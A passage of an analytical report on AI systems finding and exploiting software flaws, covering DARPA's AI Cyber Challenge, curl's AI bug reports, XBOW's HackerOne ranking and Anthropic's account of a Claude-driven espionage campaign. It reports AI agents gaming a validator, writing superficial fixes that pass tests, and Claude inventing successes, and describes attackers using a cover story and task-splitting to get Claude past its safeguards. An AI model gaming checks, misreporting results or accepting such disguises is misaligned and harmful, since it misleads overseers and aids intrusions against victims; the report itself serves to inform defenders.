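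The team then searched for the same flaw by fuzzing but did not find it in 150 hours of processor time. The flaw had survived earlier fuzzing because one of the usual set-ups for SQLite left out the feature concerned and another used an older version of the code. The team thought a fuzzer built for that target would probably be at least as effective as the agent. The team did not report how many of the agent's runs found nothing, so the case shows that an agent could find such a flaw but not how often it would.

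A crash proves that something is wrong with a program, but the flaw is a vulnerability only if an outsider can trigger it and gain something by doing so. In September 2025 a researcher accurately reported a mistake in curl, a free program for moving data across the internet. In *A new breed of analyzers*, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2025), explained that it never counted as a vulnerability because the surrounding code was broken in another way, so nobody could have reached the mistake. It took people who knew the code to settle this. An AI system can produce a plausible suspicion in seconds, but determining whether an outsider could exploit the flaw is the hard step for it.

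### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest test of AI systems working without human help was the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. It began in 2023 with 42 teams, and seven reached the final in August 2025. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the final from the organisers' database and the code of all seven systems. Many of these researchers work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team.

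The systems ran for about 143 hours with no human help. Each team had $85,000 to spend on computing and $50,000 on language models. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in real open-source projects written in C and Java. They based most of these on old flaws but wrote them afresh, so that a language model could not have memorised the answers in training. To score for finding a flaw, a system had to submit an input that made the program misbehave, and a plausible description was not enough. A working fix earned more points.

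| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Fixed | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Average time to a fix | 2 hours | 45 minutes |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

The figures for the final come from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA first gave the number of planted flaws as 70 and later corrected it to 63, so some accounts still list a lower success rate of 77%.

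The 54 finds are the combined total of seven systems, and many of the flaws were fairly easy to find. Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer, with no language model, on the parts of the software that contained planted flaws. It found 34 of the 63 flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C projects but only 4 of the 23 in Java projects.

Together, the finalists found 22 flaws that this fuzzer missed, and Zhang and colleagues gave most of the credit to the language models. In 15 of the 22 cases, the organisers had given the systems a recent change to the code, which greatly narrowed the search. Other flaws could be reached only with inputs that random alteration almost never produces, such as a valid PDF containing a particular kind of form. The models could work out the required format from the source code and write a matching file. They failed to reach flaws behind several steps of encoding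 or encryption, where small errors in reasoning added up.

Basic engineering decided much of the ranking. Team Atlanta won with nearly 80% more points than the runner-up, largely because its system kept working throughout. One project needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably knocked out two of the competing systems. One planted flaw made the program crash only on the second attempt, so systems that tried their evidence once threw away a correct answer. Zhang and colleagues estimated that a system that used only standard techniques, but used them reliably, would have finished in the top three.

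The 18 real flaws are better evidence than the planted ones of how well the systems could find unknown flaws, because nobody had put them there to be found. Twelve were in Java projects and six in C projects. The software's maintainers found and fixed one of the C flaws in parallel. The systems produced fixes for 11 of the Java flaws and none of the C flaws. DARPA did not say how serious the 18 were.

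DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task and compared it with bug bounties, the rewards that software makers pay to outsiders who report flaws, which range from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands. This comparison makes the systems look cheaper than they were. According to Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*, the $152 is the cost of one success, which could be a proof that a flaw existed, a fix, a verdict on somebody else's report, or a bundle linking these together. One flaw could therefore yield several successes for each of several teams. The seven systems spent $359,000 in total, or about $5,000 for each of 72 different flaws, 54 planted and 18 real. This figure is rough because it includes the cost of the fixes and of seven teams searching the same code, but leaves out two years of work building the systems. It would still be a reasonable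 price for a serious flaw, but not for a trivial one.

Fixes were harder to check than discoveries. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws, with the evidence for each, to two AI agents: Claude Code and a simple repair agent from Team Atlanta. Claude Code wrote 53 fixes that passed every automatic test, and the repair agent wrote 57. Experts who read them found that 20 of Claude Code's fixes (38%) and 26 of the repair agent's (46%) were wrong. Many of the wrong fixes stopped the crash without removing its cause, for instance by cutting off an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds. A defender with a bad fix may believe the problem is gone, and an attacker who finds the flaw needs only one input that works.

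### How often a model misses a flaw or invents one

The competition shows what large systems found after many attempts, but it is little evidence of how reliable a single attempt is. Security researcher Sean Heelan measured this in 2025 with OpenAI's o3 model, in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*. He had already found, by hand, a flaw in the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. The kernel is the core of the operating system, so a flaw there can give an attacker control of the whole machine.

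Heelan gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code that contained the flaw and told it what type of flaw to look for. The model had no tools, so it could not run anything. In 100 runs of the same request, it found the flaw in 8 and reported that there was no flaw in 66. Heelan counted another 28 reports of flaws that weren't there. These figures add up to 102, and he did not explain the difference. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model from Anthropic, found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and its predecessor never found it.

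Heelan then gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code, and its success rate on the same flaw fell to 1 run in 100. But among the other reports, he found a flaw he had not known about. It was a use-after-free, in which one part of a program frees memory that another part is still using. Finding it required considering two connections to the same session, with one logging off while the other was still busy. Heelan put the ratio of useful reports to noise at about 1 to 50.

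Repeated runs can make up for a low success rate. If each run has an 8% chance of finding the flaw and the runs are independent, ten runs have a 57% chance of finding it and fifty have a 98% chance. At a 1% success rate, it takes about 70 runs to reach a 50% chance. But more runs also produce more false reports. At the 8% rate, fifty runs would produce about 4 correct reports and 14 false ones, and somebody would have to tell them apart.

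In this experiment, Heelan checked o3's reports himself. He also chose the code, named the type of flaw, and knew the software well enough to recognise a true report. His result fits NCSC's view that AI would help experts work faster. He wrote that o3 could make expert researchers far more productive but was not about to replace them. Some of o3's reports on the first flaw also showed him that his own proposed fix was incomplete.

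### What false reports cost

Many people who used AI to look for flaws in 2025 did not confirm that the flaws were real. Curl had paid bounties for security flaws since 2019, spending a little over $90,000 on 81 genuine ones. *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) described about 20% of the reports received that year, as of July, as "AI slop". Only about 5% of the year's reports had identified a real vulnerability. The other three quarters were neither slop nor real vulnerabilities, although Stenberg suspected that AI had a part in many of those as well.

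In an interview with the analyst firm RedMonk, *How Daniel Stenberg, founder of cURL, is Navigating the AI Onslop*, Stenberg said these reports named functions that did not exist or quoted incorrect output. Three or four members of the seven-person team each spent between half an hour and three hours on every report, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report. Eight arrived in one week. The project suspended the bounty from 1 February 2026, according to Hackaday's *The curl project drops bug bounties due to AI slop* (2026).

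Useful reports began to arrive within weeks of Stenberg's complaint. In August 2025 the Big Sleep team reported a real vulnerability in curl. Stenberg thought it was the project's first accurate security report that seemed to come from AI, though he could not tell how much of the work people had done. In September the researcher Joshua Rogers sent him a list of more than two hundred possible problems, found mostly with an AI code analyser called ZeroPath. Rogers and Stanislav Fort of Aisle, a company with its own AI tools, later sent more lists.

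The curl team made about 50 fixes from the first list. By the middle of October it had gone through all 809 suspected problems and had confirmed and fixed about 15% of them, or roughly 120, according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*. Some of the rest were mistaken, but many were too minor to bother with. Most of the genuine problems were small bugs, such as mixed-up variables and memory leaks, and few had anything to do with security. Stenberg called the new tools an evolution more than a revolution, since his project routinely fixes several hundred bugs per release.

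He was still impressed, because curl's developers had for years been running every analyser they could get. He thought the AI tools found so much partly because they could read all of the code at once. The older analysers needed a finished build, and curl has so many optional parts that nobody can build every combination. The new tools also detected where code didn't match its comments or the rules of an internet protocol.

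The curl project thus received both worthless and excellent AI reports in the same year. This was partly because some reporters had better tools, but also because they differed in whether their mistakes had consequences for them. People hoping for a bounty lost nothing by sending a false report, even though the curl team lost an afternoon to it. Rogers and Fort were specialists who stayed in touch with the team and wanted to improve their tools. An attacker can't leave false leads for volunteers to check, but with open-source software can test each lead on a private copy for as long as necessary without anyone noticing.

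### A flaw, an exploit and a break-in

After finding a flaw, an attacker still has to write an exploit for it. For a memory flaw, this usually means turning a crash into control of the program despite the protections built into modern systems. The attacker then has to reach a machine that runs the flawed version, use the exploit there, and avoid being caught.

Nearly all the results from 2024 and 2025 described above stop at the first of these. Big Sleep crashed a copy of SQLite that had extra debugging checks switched on. The team judged that the flaw was probably exploitable in an ordinary copy but did not present an exploit. DARPA's competition required an input that made a program misbehave, which falls well short of taking it over. According to o3's report, an attacker could run code in the Linux kernel, but Heelan's account includes no exploit to demonstrate this. Bug-bounty programmes,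 one of which XBOW's AI system came to lead in 2025, also pay for demonstrated flaws without requiring a complete intrusion.

Only one of these cases involved real attackers, and in that case the AI was used for defense. In July 2025, Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, announced in *A summer of security* (Walker, 2025) that Big Sleep had found a critical flaw in SQLite that only attackers knew about. He wrote that Google had predicted that the flaw was about to be used and had stopped the attack first. Google believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an exploit.

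A Google spokesperson gave a more modest account in The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*. The company's analysts had found signs that attackers were preparing to use a zero-day but could not identify the flaw. They passed the clues to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to find it. The agent's work was useful, but much easier than finding a flaw without such clues, because people had already detected the threat and had good reason to believe the flaw existed.

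Nobody outside Google can check its account. The company refused to give technical details, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability*, so it is unclear what clues the agent received or how Google knew an attack was coming. SecurityWeek also noted that the US government's list of flaws known to have been exploited included none in SQLite, but this is weak evidence against Google because the list is incomplete and would not include a foiled attack. The flaw itself was real, since SQLite's developers had released a fix for it in late June.

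Attackers can also exploit known flaws, as the Equifax thieves did, and an AI agent doing so would need none of the skills that DARPA tested. Progress in finding zero-days matters most for well-defended targets that install updates on time.

### How fast the 2025 results dated

Within months, software developers were describing better security reports. In April 2026 Stenberg wrote that the flood of slop at curl had become a flood of ordinary security reports, many of them really good, and that he was spending hours a day on them. The programmer Willison (2026) quoted this remark on his weblog and also quoted the developers of the Firefox browser, who described the same change from unwanted slop to very good reports over "a few short months". They said that the models had become much more capable and that they themselves had become much better at steering the models, running them on a large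 scale and filtering out the noise. The second reason amounts to better confirmation, which was the weak point of Heelan's experiment a year earlier.

That same April, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so good at finding flaws that only selected organisations would get it at first, to give them time to repair their software before others had access. Curl was among the projects offered access. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that somebody with access to the model scanned about 178,000 lines of curl's code and sent Stenberg the result in May. It listed five vulnerabilities that the model had "confirmed" by reading the code again. The curl team judged only one of them to be a real vulnerability, of low severity. Three others were behaviours that curl's documentation already described, and one was an ordinary bug. The scan also found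 about twenty bugs unrelated to security, with hardly any false alarms.

Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing" and saw no evidence that it was much better than the AI tools he already had. His opinion is valuable because he had no product to sell and knew the code better than anyone. But curl was a poor test for comparing models. Other AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 fixes there over the previous eight to ten months, including a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. With the easily found flaws gone, even a far better model might have found little. Curl still had flaws, though, since researchers reported more suspected ones while he was drafting his account. He acknowledged that Mythos might do much better on other software.

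He had no such doubts about AI tools in general. They found far more flaws than any earlier tool, though he had never seen them find a new kind, and none of the flaws found in curl since October 2023 had been of high severity. In 2025 Heelan had needed expert knowledge to get one new flaw from a hundred runs. A year later Stenberg wrote that anyone with some time and a willingness to experiment could find security problems, and that any project that had not yet scanned its code with AI would probably find a huge number of flaws. Attackers can run the same tools on that code in the meantime.

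## What did it mean that an AI system topped a bug-bounty ranking?

In June 2025 an AI system called XBOW reached first place in the US ranking of HackerOne, a website where companies invite outsiders to look for flaws in their software, often for a reward. XBOW attacked live websites from the outside, whereas Big Sleep and the systems in DARPA's competition had source code to read.

The company behind it, also called XBOW, sells automated penetration tests, which look for weaknesses in a system by attacking it with the owner's permission. Oege de Moor, who had overseen the coding assistant Copilot at GitHub, founded the company in January 2024. It had just raised $75 million when the ranking made the news, according to *One of the best hackers in the US is an AI bot*, a Bloomberg report in The Star. Most of the details of the result come from XBOW, which was describing its own product.

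### How HackerOne keeps score

Each company on HackerOne runs a programme that sets which systems outsiders may test and how. Bug-bounty programmes pay for valid reports, while vulnerability disclosure programmes generally do not.

HackerOne ranks hackers by reputation, a running score that starts at 100. Under the current rules in HackerOne's *Reputation*, a hacker gets 7 points for each report a company accepts. A bounty adds 10 to 50 more, depending on how it compares with what that company usually pays. A hacker loses 5 points for an invalid report, or none if they withdraw it first.

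The score therefore rewards volume as well as severity. The best possible report earns 57 points, and eight accepted reports with no bounty earn 56. HackerOne acknowledged years ago in *Expanding Reputation* that the score "occasionally obscured quality over quantity". It added two averages to correct for this: Signal, the average number of points per report, and Impact, the average number of points per bounty. But the ranking that XBOW led used reputation, as HackerOne co-founder Prins confirmed in *What We’ve Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity*.

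XBOW's head of security later wrote in the company's own account, *XBOW on HackerOne*, that the system had also come first in the global ranking for the second quarter of 2025 (Waisman, 2025).

### What happened to 1,060 reports

XBOW's *The Road to Top 1*, published on 24 June 2025, reports that the company made nearly 1,060 submissions and breaks them down by outcome. The definitions of these outcomes below follow HackerOne's *Report States*.

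| Outcome | Meaning | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | The company has dealt with the flaw | 130 |
| Triaged | The company accepts that the flaw is real but has not fixed it | 303 |
| New | Nobody has checked the report yet | 33 |
| Pending review | HackerOne has made a first check and the company has yet to decide | 125 |
| Duplicate | The company already knew about the problem | 208 |
| Informative | The information is valid but requires no action | 209 |
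| Not applicable | The report shows no valid, reproducible flaw | 36 |

These add up to 1,044, and XBOW did not explain the difference. Companies had accepted 433 of the 1,044 reports (the resolved and triaged ones), or 41%. The share is 49% without the 158 reports still waiting for a decision, and would be 57% if companies later accepted all of them.

XBOW wrote in the same post that programme owners had confirmed every submission as a real security issue that needed action. That does not fit the tally, in which 245 reports were classed as informative or not applicable and another 158 had no final verdict.

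The accepted share understates how often XBOW found something real. Most duplicates are probably genuine flaws that someone else had reported first, and counting duplicates as real brings the share of decided reports to 72%. XBOW also said that many of the reports marked "informative" concerned kinds of flaw that the target company's rules excluded. By comparison, HackerOne put the valid share of all submissions in March 2026 at roughly a quarter, according to The CyberSec Guru's *What Happened to HackerOne?*. AI-written junk had probably lowered that figure.

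XBOW's results varied a lot between companies. In the online discussion *XBOW, an autonomous penetration tester, has reached the top spot on HackerOne*, one participant counted 22 valid reports out of 24 closed ones at Disney but only 3 out of 43 at AT&T. Another replied that AT&T's rules excluded much more. Both wrote under pseudonyms, so these numbers deserve some caution.

The scoring rules suited this pattern. At 7 points each, 433 accepted reports would earn about 3,000 points before any bounties. The 36 invalid ones would subtract at most 180 points, and probably much less, because XBOW's staff withdrew most of them. XBOW also wrote that most of the 303 triaged reports had gone to disclosure programmes, which usually offer no money to attract the best hackers.

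The company's figures on severity are harder to interpret. It said that over 90 days programme owners had rated 54 of its reports critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low. Those 885 reports are about twice as many as companies had accepted in total, so at least half were duplicates, rejected or still undecided. Outsiders can't tell how many of the 54 critical reports were in that group.

### What people did

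XBOW described its system as fully autonomous and needing no human input. Its own account, however, includes a good deal of human work:

- Staff built a system that scored possible targets on signals such as login forms, firewalls and the number of reachable pages. It also compared screenshots so that XBOW would not waste time on copies of the same site.
- They turned the programmes' rules into data with the help of language models and some manual work. This went wrong at least once, and XBOW was thrown out of a programme that banned automatic scanners.
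- They wrote programs to check whether the flaws were real.
- They reviewed every report before submitting it.

De Moor described the division of labour more modestly in CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*. A person gives XBOW a web address and perhaps a login, and it then works alone until it reports its results. Engineers treat a task that takes more than 100 attempts as a sign that the model needs adjusting. In this report's terms, XBOW had a very high share of execution, while people kept decision authority over where it attacked and what it submitted.

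When HackerOne admitted automated hackers, or "hackbots", in February 2025, it required human experts to investigate and confirm every finding before submission (HackerOne's *Welcome, Hackbots*). XBOW said that its staff reviewed the reports to comply with this policy. It did not say how many findings they rejected, so we can't tell how much of the accuracy that made XBOW stand out came from human review.

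### Why the validators mattered

XBOW called its automatic checks validators, and they were probably its most important contribution. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a New York University professor working at XBOW, explained why they were necessary. *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2025) uses the example of a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease affecting one person in 10,000. Among a million people, the test would find 99 of the 100 who are ill but would also flag 9,999 who are healthy, so only about 1% of those who test positive would have the disease. Vulnerabilities are rare too, so even a very accurate model will produce mostly false alarms.

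Letting the model run commands does not solve this. In one of his examples, a typing mistake made an agent read the password file on its own machine, and the agent treated the file as proof that it had broken into a server. NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* quotes him giving his audience reasons "not to trust language models when they tell you there's a vulnerability".

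The agent has to submit evidence of a flaw, and a validator, which is ordinary code without any AI, tests it. One common flaw, cross-site scripting, lets an attacker run code in a website visitor's browser. To test for it, the validator opens the page in its own browser and checks whether the code runs. For a flaw that lets outsiders send commands to a site's database, the agent supplies two requests, one telling the database to wait one second and the other five seconds. The validator sends both and times the replies.

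A stronger check is to hide a long random string where no outsider should be able to read it. An agent that returns the string must have got in. But hiding the string on a server usually requires the owner's help, so XBOW mostly had to use other checks on HackerOne, some of which let through more false alarms.

Dolan-Gavitt described three cases in which the agent passed the test for cross-site scripting by exploiting a gap in the test instead of finding a flaw in the website. His team had to repair the test each time.

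De Moor put the false-positive rate at between 0 and 10%, depending on the type of flaw. That is his own figure, and some of XBOW's validators used a language model. Even so, it is far better than the result Heelan got from o3, which was roughly one useful report in fifty, and it spared the companies most of the checking that had worn out curl's volunteers. Prins, who had seen many reports of imaginary flaws on HackerOne, particularly praised the validators.

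### Skilled hacker or tireless one?

Waisman wrote that the ranking proved AI could perform "at the highest level of security research", and there is some evidence for this. According to de Moor, XBOW found flaws at Amazon, Disney, PayPal and Sony, whose websites many people had already tested. It also found a previously unknown flaw, affecting more than 2,000 machines, in GlobalProtect, software from the security company Palo Alto that employees use to connect to their company's network from outside. Before going on HackerOne, XBOW had solved 85% of 104 challenges, de Moor told Sequoia Capital, one of its investors, in *XBOW CEO and GitHub Copilot Creator Oege de Moor*. XBOW had written the challenges itself so that no model could have seen the answers in training.

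People outside the company questioned the significance of XBOW's findings. Prins told CyberScoop that tools like XBOW excelled in volume but not yet in "business impact". He put XBOW's score at around 17, apparently on the Impact scale of 0 to 50, which would suggest that its typical bounty was no higher than the programme's average. Amélie Koran, a security specialist who had worked for Walmart and the US government, looked at XBOW's public profile and found mostly "surface material", the kind of flaw that automation finds easily. De Moor disagreed and promised to publish more complex examples.

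Casey Ellis, founder of the rival platform Bugcrowd, thought the flaws varied widely in severity but were all easy to test for and easy for a program to confirm. This fits what Dolan-Gavitt said about the limits of validators. A program can confirm that code ran in a browser, but it can't easily check whether one user should be allowed to see another's data, because the answer depends on what the website is for. De Moor gave the example of a medical site, where XBOW had to be told that prescriptions were private. It did not distinguish between a pharmacist, who may look at many patients' prescriptions, and a patient, who may not.

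In a separate trial on open-source web applications, 46% of the flaws XBOW reported were the simplest form of cross-site scripting. A validator existed for that type of flaw, and the agent could attack each application a hundred times.

XBOW's own figures support Prins and Ellis, although both had reason to play down a machine because each helped found a business that depends on human hackers. The ranking shows that XBOW could find common flaws across a great many websites faster than any one person could, but not that it could match the best hackers on a difficult target. Some common flaws are serious, including those that let an outsider run commands on a server, and experts have never examined most websites.

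The contest was also uneven, because a company with expert staff and millions in funding was competing mainly with individuals. The bounties XBOW earned did not cover the cost of running it.

### How HackerOne ranks machines now

On 5 August 2025 HackerOne began to separate individual hackers from what it called AI-powered collectives. The reason given in its *Hacking in the Age of AI* was that people and bots contribute in fundamentally different ways. Visitors can now filter the rankings by individuals or collectives and by paying or non-paying programmes, and one ranking counts only points from high- and critical-severity flaws (HackerOne's *Leaderboards*). Two weeks after the split, Waisman announced that XBOW would stop trying to climb the rankings.

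In September HackerOne added a reward scheme that gives 3 points for a minor flaw, 50 for a critical one and none for reports to disclosure programmes (HackerOne's *Hacker Milestone Rewards Program*). Most of XBOW's 303 triaged reports would have earned nothing under this scheme. HackerOne has since created separate accounts for businesses. According to an outside review, pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), HackerOne also permanently bans hackers after a third offence of AI misuse, such as inventing fixes or sending masses of poor reports to be first in the queue.

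Some software projects now screen bug reporters for accuracy themselves. Node.js, a widely used tool for running web software, began requiring reporters to have a minimum Signal score after a flood of poor reports (Node.js, *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports*, 2026).

In August 2026 the security company Shinobi (2026) wrote that its AI tester led HackerOne's business ranking. Of the 161 findings it listed, 130 involved logins, permissions or the logic of the application, and only 6 were cross-site scripting. Companies accepted more than 80% of the tester's reports and marked the rest as duplicates. This is again a vendor's account, and Shinobi's staff checked every report by hand and mostly submitted the serious ones. But if the account is roughly right, the weakness that XBOW's critics noticed in 2025 had largely disappeared a year later.

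Small teams could do similar work. According to PentesterLab (2026), two independent hackers spent five months building a bot that found 126 flaws. Companies had accepted or were still considering 77 of them, and 35 were duplicates. The other 14 (11%) were informative or not applicable, compared with 23% for XBOW.

### From a bug report to a break-in

A bug hunter has permission to attack and stops once the flaw is proven. HackerOne's *Code of Conduct* bans phishing, heavy traffic and attacks that disrupt users. XBOW's work was closest to the first days of the Equifax breach, before the theft began. The ranking is not evidence of whether XBOW could carry out the later stages of an attack, such as moving through a network and getting data out unnoticed.

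The ranking also gives little evidence of how XBOW would fare against active defenders. XBOW met automatic defences, and Dolan-Gavitt's team adjusted one of its checks to help the agent get past web firewalls. But the companies had invited the attacks, so their security staff had little reason to hunt for the attacker and shut it out. XBOW could also leave any website that was too hard and try another, which a spy with a single target cannot do.

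A criminal who will attack any vulnerable website needs neither a reviewer nor a programme's permission. A system that finds common flaws on hundreds of websites is more useful to that criminal than one that makes a single brilliant discovery. XBOW lost money on its bounties, but a stolen customer database can be worth far more than the bounty for the flaw that exposed it.

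## What happened in the espionage campaign of September 2025?

According to Anthropic, spies used Claude Code in September 2025 to attack organisations that, unlike XBOW's targets, had not given permission. They used it at every stage of an intrusion, from the first scan to the theft of data. Anthropic believes that the group, GTG-1002, worked for the Chinese state.

Nearly all the public information about the campaign comes from Anthropic. The fullest account is its 13-page report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which it released on 13 November with a shorter post of the same title. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, added some details when he testified to Congress on 17 December. His testimony is in the House Homeland Security Committee's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

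GTG-1002 targeted roughly 30 organisations: large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It said the attackers had broken into major technology companies and government agencies, but it did not name the victims and described the stolen data only in general terms.

### How the attackers set up Claude

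The attackers built a framework around Claude Code. One instance of Claude split an attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network, testing a password or copying a table, and other instances carried them out. The framework tracked each attack's progress, collected the results and used them to shape the next requests. An attack could therefore continue over several days without anyone having to reconstruct what had happened.

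Most of the hacking tools were open-source programs that penetration testers use every day: network scanners, tools for attacking databases, password crackers and programs for analysing other software. The attackers focused their own work on connecting these tools to Claude through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets a language model operate external software. This allowed Claude to run commands on remote machines, control a web browser, analyse code and test whether a flaw was exploitable.

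The attackers also set up a way to receive "callbacks", in which a successful trial exploit makes the target's computer contact a server that the attacker controls. This contact shows that the exploit worked, regardless of the model's output. XBOW's validators served the same purpose on HackerOne.

Splitting the work into small jobs also helped the attackers avoid detection, because each job looked like ordinary security work. The operators posed as security testers. According to Graham, they spread the work over many accounts and hid the source of their traffic by sending it through a private network.

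Anthropic called the operation highly sophisticated but warned that less experienced groups might now be able to carry out similar attacks. These statements are consistent if the skill and money went mainly into the framework and the disguise, since the tools were free. Once someone publishes a similar framework, other attackers no longer have to build one.

### From a list of targets to stolen data

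Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases. In the first, the operators did most of the work. They chose the targets, entered them into the framework and used a cover story to get Claude to cooperate. Claude did very little until the framework prompted it to start reconnaissance.

In the second phase, reconnaissance, Claude examined several targets at once and kept a separate record for each. It listed the systems it could reach, studied how they checked logins and looked for weaknesses. It catalogued hundreds of services with little guidance from the operators. In one of the successful intrusions, Claude mapped the victim's internal network and identified its databases and the systems that ran its automated jobs. An outsider can't normally see these, so the phases probably overlapped.

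The third phase was finding and testing vulnerabilities. In Anthropic's main example, Claude found a flaw that allows server-side request forgery, in which an outsider tricks a server into sending requests for them, possibly to internal systems they can't reach themselves. Claude looked up ways to exploit the flaw, wrote the code and confirmed by callback that it worked. An operator read its findings and approved the break-in. Claude then used the exploit to get in and began listing the services inside.

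Anthropic did not say whether anyone had known about this flaw. Graham told Congress that the campaign had used no fundamentally new techniques. In that respect, the campaign was more like the Equifax theft than Big Sleep's discoveries.

In the fourth phase, Claude collected credentials and used them to move through the network. It took certificates from configuration files and tested the credentials against databases, internal programs and logging systems. It worked out which systems each credential opened and how much access it gave. The operators reviewed the credentials and decided whether Claude could enter particularly sensitive systems.

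METR's agents had handled credentials badly in 2023, and the NCSC's analysts had expected AI to give even highly capable states only minimal help with lateral movement.

In the fifth phase, Claude collected and sorted data. At one technology company, it logged in to a database with stolen credentials, worked out how the tables fitted together, and extracted account details and password hashes (scrambled versions of passwords). It identified the accounts with the most privileges and created an account as a back door. It then downloaded the results, sorted them by their value to an intelligence service and wrote a summary. An operator read the summary and approved the final selection of data to take.

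The sixth phase, documentation, ran through the whole campaign. Claude kept files on the services it had discovered, the credentials and data it had taken, and the methods it had used. These files allowed one operator to take over from another, or to restart an attack after an interruption. Anthropic also wrote that evidence, which it did not describe, suggested GTG-1002 had passed its access to other teams once it had the intelligence it wanted. If Anthropic is right, spying on some victims may have continued without Claude, where the company could not see it.

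Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work, although it sometimes invented results. Most of the attempted intrusions failed. If the "handful" that succeeded means three to five, the attackers got into 10–17% of their targets. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, suggested that Claude's false claims of success might explain the low rate. This is possible, but Anthropic cut the campaign short, and nobody knows how a human team would have done against the same organisations. A spy agency might also consider access to three or four well-chosen targets a success.

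### How Anthropic caught it

Graham said Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. The company runs automatic checks on how people use Claude, including classifiers (programs trained to flag suspicious activity) and YARA rules, which look for known patterns. One of these systems raised an alarm in mid-September, and human investigators took over.

Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the extent of the operation. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and shared information with the authorities. Its investigators used Claude to analyse the large amount of data. The company later improved its classifiers and began developing systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

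At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner asked why detection had taken about two weeks. Graham blamed the hidden traffic, the small, harmless-looking jobs and the cover story. Two weeks is short compared with the 76 days of the Equifax attack, but it was evidently long enough for the attackers to get into several organisations and take data.

Anthropic could ban the group's Claude accounts, but the victims had to close any back doors in their databases themselves after Anthropic notified them.

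### Was it the Chinese state?

Anthropic said in its post that it had "high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored, but it did not explain why there or in the full report. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) pointed this out and reported China's response. On 14 November Lin Jian, a spokesman for the Chinese foreign ministry, said he was not familiar with the report, criticised "accusations made without evidence" and said that China opposed hacking. Any government would probably have denied the accusation, whether or not it was true, but Anthropic had indeed published no evidence by then of who the attackers were.

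Graham gave three reasons a month later. The first was technical evidence from the network that hid the attackers' traffic. The second was that the targets matched known targets of the Chinese government. The third was that the operators kept to the Chinese working day, took lunch breaks and observed Chinese national holidays.

Working hours are weak evidence because several other countries share China's time zone and an impostor could copy the schedule. The holidays would be stronger evidence, but Graham did not say which ones. China's long autumn holiday begins on 1 October, and a ten-day investigation that started in mid-September should have ended before then. Perhaps Anthropic also looked at older activity on the same accounts. The technical evidence may be the strongest of the three, but the public can't judge it because Graham did not describe it.

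According to The Stack, a technology news site, a well-known security researcher who calls himself The Grugq asked why Chinese hackers had to use Anthropic's AI if China was doing so well in the field. Graham, who was asking Congress to keep American restrictions on chip exports, said that Claude was the better tool because those restrictions had held Chinese developers back.

Earlier reports make it more plausible that Chinese hackers used an American model, as Anthropic said, although those reports concern other operations. The Stack noted that OpenAI and the security firm Volexity had reported in October 2025 that groups with suspected links to China were using AI in their attacks.

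In September 2026 Anthropic called the campaign "suspected state-sponsored", which sounds less certain than "high confidence". It did not say it had changed its mind, and it used the same phrase for other groups in that report, so the difference may mean nothing.

### What outsiders could check

Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, which reports on intrusions usually include. These are traces, such as internet addresses and the digital fingerprints of files, that other organisations can search for in their own systems. According to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised Anthropic for leaving them out, and Daniel Card, another security researcher, called the affair "a marketing stunt".

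A specialist in offensive security who writes as djnn complained that hardly anything in the report was verifiable. The Stack quoted him asking which tools the attackers had used, what they had taken and who was at risk. Murray, who works at the University of Melbourne, compared the report with one by US and allied agencies on Chinese espionage, which included detailed indicators. Without such indicators, he wrote, defenders could not tell whether the same campaign had hit them.

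Graham's testimony partly answers this criticism. He said that Anthropic had collected technical indicators and shared them with partners, including other AI laboratories with which it had information-sharing agreements. Those partners could therefore look for the same attackers, but a hospital's security team or an independent researcher could not. Graham did not explain why the company had not published the indicators. It may have wanted to protect the victims or to avoid showing the attackers what it knew.

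Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only how people used Claude, and Claude sometimes claimed successes that had not happened. A record of Claude reporting a break-in is therefore poor evidence that one took place. Anthropic wrote that its investigation had "validated" the handful of intrusions, but it did not say how, or whether the victims had confirmed them. A statement from a single victim, based on its own records, would be better evidence than a long list of indicators such as internet addresses.

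Anthropic also overstated the speed of the attack at first, claiming in its post that Claude had made "thousands of requests per second" at the peak. The next day it publicly corrected this to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second", a rate hundreds of times lower. The figure in the full report agrees with the correction. But neither document gives the period over which Claude made those thousands of requests, so the number is still not very informative.

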